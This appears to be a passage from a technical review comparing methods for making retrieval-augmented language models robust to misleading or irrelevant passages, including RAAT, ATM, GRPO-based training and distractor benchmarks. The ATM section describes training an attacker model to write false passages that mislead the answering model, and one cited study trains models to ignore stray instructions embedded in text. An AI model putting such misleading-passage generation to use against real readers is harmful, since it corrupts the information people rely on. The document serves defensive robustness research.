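RetRobust, an earlier method, pairs each question with one passage, drawn at random from the top-ranked, low-ranked and unrelated ones. Ordinary training on all four contexts is a closer baseline for RAAT, which beat it by 2.08 points. This baseline achieved 79% of RAAT's improvement over training on correct passages alone. It also raised F1 by 5.16 points when the model read only the correct passage. Part of that gain may come from additional updates, because training on all four contexts uses each question four times per pass.

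As one would expect, removing the gap penalty slightly improved the model's score with false passages but lowered it by 2.88 points with irrelevant ones, which RAAT rarely selects. Removing the classifier lowered the score by only 0.49 points, which could easily be due to chance with 3,000 questions and no repeated runs.

The ablations omit the most informative control, which would keep the penalty and the classifier but train on a randomly chosen context instead of the hardest one. RetRobust chooses at random, but from a set without false passages, so it can't serve as this control. It is therefore unclear whether choosing the hardest context improved the results.

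### RAAT against randomly chosen passages

An independent comparison makes the maximum look less useful. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained two generations of Llama models with several methods and tested them on four datasets, using the top five retrieved passages for each question. The table gives average F1.

| Passages or method used in training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
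|---|---|---|
| Passage containing the answer, if retrieved | 51.49 | 56.71 |
| Top-ranked passage | 53.50 | 59.02 |
| Random choice from the retrieved passages | 53.10 | 58.92 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 51.85 | 56.64 |
| RetRobust | 52.16 | 58.48 |
| RAAT | 50.99 | 54.44 |
| IRM | 57.72 | 58.00 |

Training on randomly chosen retrieved passages beat RAAT by 2.11 points with the older model and 4.48 with the newer one. Even training on passages retrieved for a different question did slightly better than RAAT.

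Different test conditions probably explain much of the conflict with Fang and colleagues' results. Fang and colleagues tested on the same three kinds of added passage they used in training, including false ones. Ding and colleagues tested on whatever the retriever returned, which would seldom include a passage with a deliberately altered answer. RAAT may still be better against false passages, but it was a poor choice for ordinary retrieval errors here. It is also unclear whether the methods used equal compute, since RAAT needs four losses per question.

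IRM penalises the variance of the loss across different sets of passages. It had the best score with Llama 2, so this penalty can help without choosing the hardest set, as RAAT does. With Llama 3, IRM scored below random choice. The gap between the best and worst of the seven methods in the table also narrowed, from 6.73 points with Llama 2 to 4.58 with Llama 3.

Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training matters less as models improve. In a separate test of models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, models with up to 3 billion learned more from passages containing the answer, while larger ones learned more from random passages. Increasing the number of random passages from zero to three raised Llama 2's F1 by about 3 points on HotpotQA and 4 on Natural Questions.

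### ATM

RAAT selects from passages that already exist. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, train a second language model, the attacker, to write new false passages. The attacker and the answering model take turns:

1. The attacker writes several false passages for each question.
2. The program gives the answering model one false passage at a time and measures its perplexity on the correct answer.
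3. The attacker trains to prefer the passage with the highest perplexity over the one with the lowest.
4. The answering model trains to give the correct answer from a shuffled mixture of retrieved and false passages.

Perplexity is exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log Pₜ), where Pₜ is the probability the model gives to the t-th token of the correct answer. If the answer has two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a false passage lowers the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity rises to 7.1.

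The attacker learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let w be the passage with the higher perplexity and l the one with the lower. A(w) is the current attacker's probability of writing w, and A₀(w) is the original attacker's. The loss is

−log σ(β × [log(A(w) / A₀(w)) − log(A(l) / A₀(l))])

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the original attacker restrains the new one. At the start, the two attackers are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Making w more likely and l less likely lowers it.

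ATM's attacker learns from a reward, but whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition. Zhu and colleagues start from a standard reinforcement-learning objective, maximising the expected perplexity while staying close to the original attacker. They then replace it with DPO, which uses ordinary gradient descent on pairs of passages. DPO takes into account only which passage had the higher perplexity, whereas REINFORCE scales each update by the reward. The attacker therefore isn't trained by reinforcement learning in the narrower sense used for Maharana and Bansal's controller.

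Its feedback is much more specific than the controller's, because every passage gets its own score from one quick calculation, without training a task model first. The drawback is that the score measures how badly a passage misleads the current model, not how much training on that passage would improve the model.

The answering model's loss is the usual loss on the correct answer, given the mixture of passages, plus 0.2 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's word probabilities with and without the false passages. The second term penalises the model for changing its answer when false passages appear.

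Zhu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the answering model. Each test question came with five retrieved passages and five false ones written by another language model, Mixtral-8×7B. The table gives F1 scores. PopQA was not in the training data.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust (13B) | 56.72 | 65.46 | 51.39 | 50.76 |
| RAAT (7B) | 55.28 | 68.02 | 52.03 | Not reported |
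| ATM before the attacker's first round | 55.73 | 70.01 | 54.26 | 44.69 |
| ATM after one round | 58.90 | 70.22 | 55.30 | 54.05 |
| ATM after two rounds | 63.23 | 72.30 | 56.31 | 48.57 |
| ATM after three rounds | 62.72 | 71.06 | 56.02 | 52.13 |

After two rounds, ATM beat RetRobust, which uses fixed noise and a larger model, by 4.9 to 6.8 points on the first three datasets. On TriviaQA and WebQuestions, ATM already had much of this lead before the first round because of the initial fine-tuning. The lead also depends on which model writes the false passages. When Llama 3 70B wrote them, RetRobust did better on Natural Questions, scoring 58.17 against ATM's best score of 55.05.

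In each round, the attacker writes its passages before its own update, and the answering model then trains on those passages. The first-round passages therefore come from an untrained attacker, and only later gains can be due to its training. On Natural Questions, the second round brought the largest gain, 4.33 points. On PopQA, the answering model was best after the first round and lost 5.48 points in the second. These results only weakly support training the attacker, at least for questions from a new source.

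A control with a frozen attacker would settle the matter, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one. In this control, the original attacker would write new passages in every round, and the answering model would train on them for just as long. Their other experiments suggest that simpler parts of the method matter a lot. Removing the divergence term lowered the best score in any round on Natural Questions from 63.23 to 57.75. Leaving out the shuffling lowered the first-round score by 2.22 points. AddSentDiverse similarly improved on AddSent by varying the distractor's position.

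### How much distracting passages still lower accuracy

*Lost in the Noise* tested seven models from 2025 on eleven tasks with several kinds of distractor, including random documents and "hard negatives", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table averages results on the three tasks that involve answering from retrieved text.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
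|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors. Random documents barely changed that score, but hard negatives lowered it by 34 points, so good accuracy on clean questions doesn't guarantee robustness. For most of the models, distractors that resemble the question do more damage than unrelated text. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so current losses may be smaller.

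The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the typical loss. It comes from the harmonic mean of the eleven scores, which a single score near zero can lower sharply. The model with the 80% drop, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one customer-service task. Its ordinary average across all eleven tasks fell by about 45%, which is still very large.

### Reinforcement learning for the answering model

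More recent work often applies reinforcement learning to the answering model, while a fixed rule chooses the distractors. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and the group's average reward replaces the baseline b in REINFORCE. If three of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.375. Correct answers then score 0.625 above the baseline and wrong ones 0.375 below it, before any scaling.

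*Lost in the Noise* compared this with other remedies. Its training data includes random documents, irrelevant chats and hard negatives, all prepared in advance. One version of the reward depends only on the final answer, and another, called RARE, adds a reward when the model quotes or paraphrases the helpful part of the context. The table shows averages over the same three retrieval tasks with hard negatives.

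| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Prompting | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning helped all three models, but the gains varied widely. For the largest model, a special prompt did almost as well as RARE. RARE beat the plain answer reward on average across all eleven tasks, but the plain answer reward did better for the 8B model on these three. *RaCoT* (2025), which prompts the model with contrasting examples, still reports a performance drop of 8.6% when misleading passages are added, the smallest among the retrieval methods it compared.

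Supervised fine-tuning lowered all three scores, although it had worked well for Fang and colleagues, who trained and tested on questions from the same datasets. This study trained on general instructions and tested on other tasks. The paper attributes the lower scores to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. The table doesn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning without distractors, so some of the gains could come from reinforcement learning alone.

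Two other designs also use distractors that no search has optimised. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) uses GRPO and 2,000 generated examples to train Qwen3-8B to ignore stray instructions in the text. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) adds one to three randomly sampled instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each example, without changing the target output. This is close to the uniform mixture for SQuAD, but it also varies the number of distractors.

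### Choosing distractors for reinforcement learning

The difficulty of a distractor matters in GRPO because the model learns nothing from a question if all the answers in a group get the same reward. Each reward then equals the baseline. A distractor that always misleads the model is therefore as useless as one that never does. If the model answers correctly with probability p and writes eight independent answers, the chance that all eight are right or all eight are wrong is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05, but less than 1% when p is 0.5.

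Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, chose distractors by watching a search agent, a language model that looks up and reads documents on its own. They first used pages that the agent opened but did not cite, then filled the remaining space with search results that it never opened. Each of the 2,815 training questions requires a chain of facts from several Wikipedia pages, and each context is up to 128,000 tokens long.

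Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on five tests of long-context reasoning rose from 53.3 to 59.0. Training on three earlier datasets with the same algorithm and settings gave averages between 53.3 and 56.5. Those datasets also have different questions and shorter contexts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of distractors contributed. A fixed rule, rather than a learned policy, chose the distractors. Lin and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints from each run, so part of the difference may be luck.

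Most of this model's gain depended on the reward. Lin and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and gave them an additional reward for naming the intermediate facts in the chain. With the same distractors but a reward for correctness only, the 4B model reached just 53.7. One likely reason is that the additional reward can differ among eight correct answers, so the model can still learn from a group in which every answer is right.

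*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) tests difficulty more directly, but with wrong answer options instead of passages. It keeps the number of distractors equal by reducing each question to the correct option and one distractor. It then compares three choices of distractor: the one that fools a reference model most often, the one that fools it least often, and a random one. The paper concludes that strong distractors are essential for learning. This may not hold for passages, because a weak distractor lets the model earn the reward by elimination when there are only two options.

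A program could try several misleading passages for each question and keep the one with which the model answers correctly about half the time. This would need no controller, but it would take more computation, since testing four passages with eight answers each requires 32 answers per question. A fair random baseline would use the same number of answers to train on four questions, each with a randomly chosen passage.
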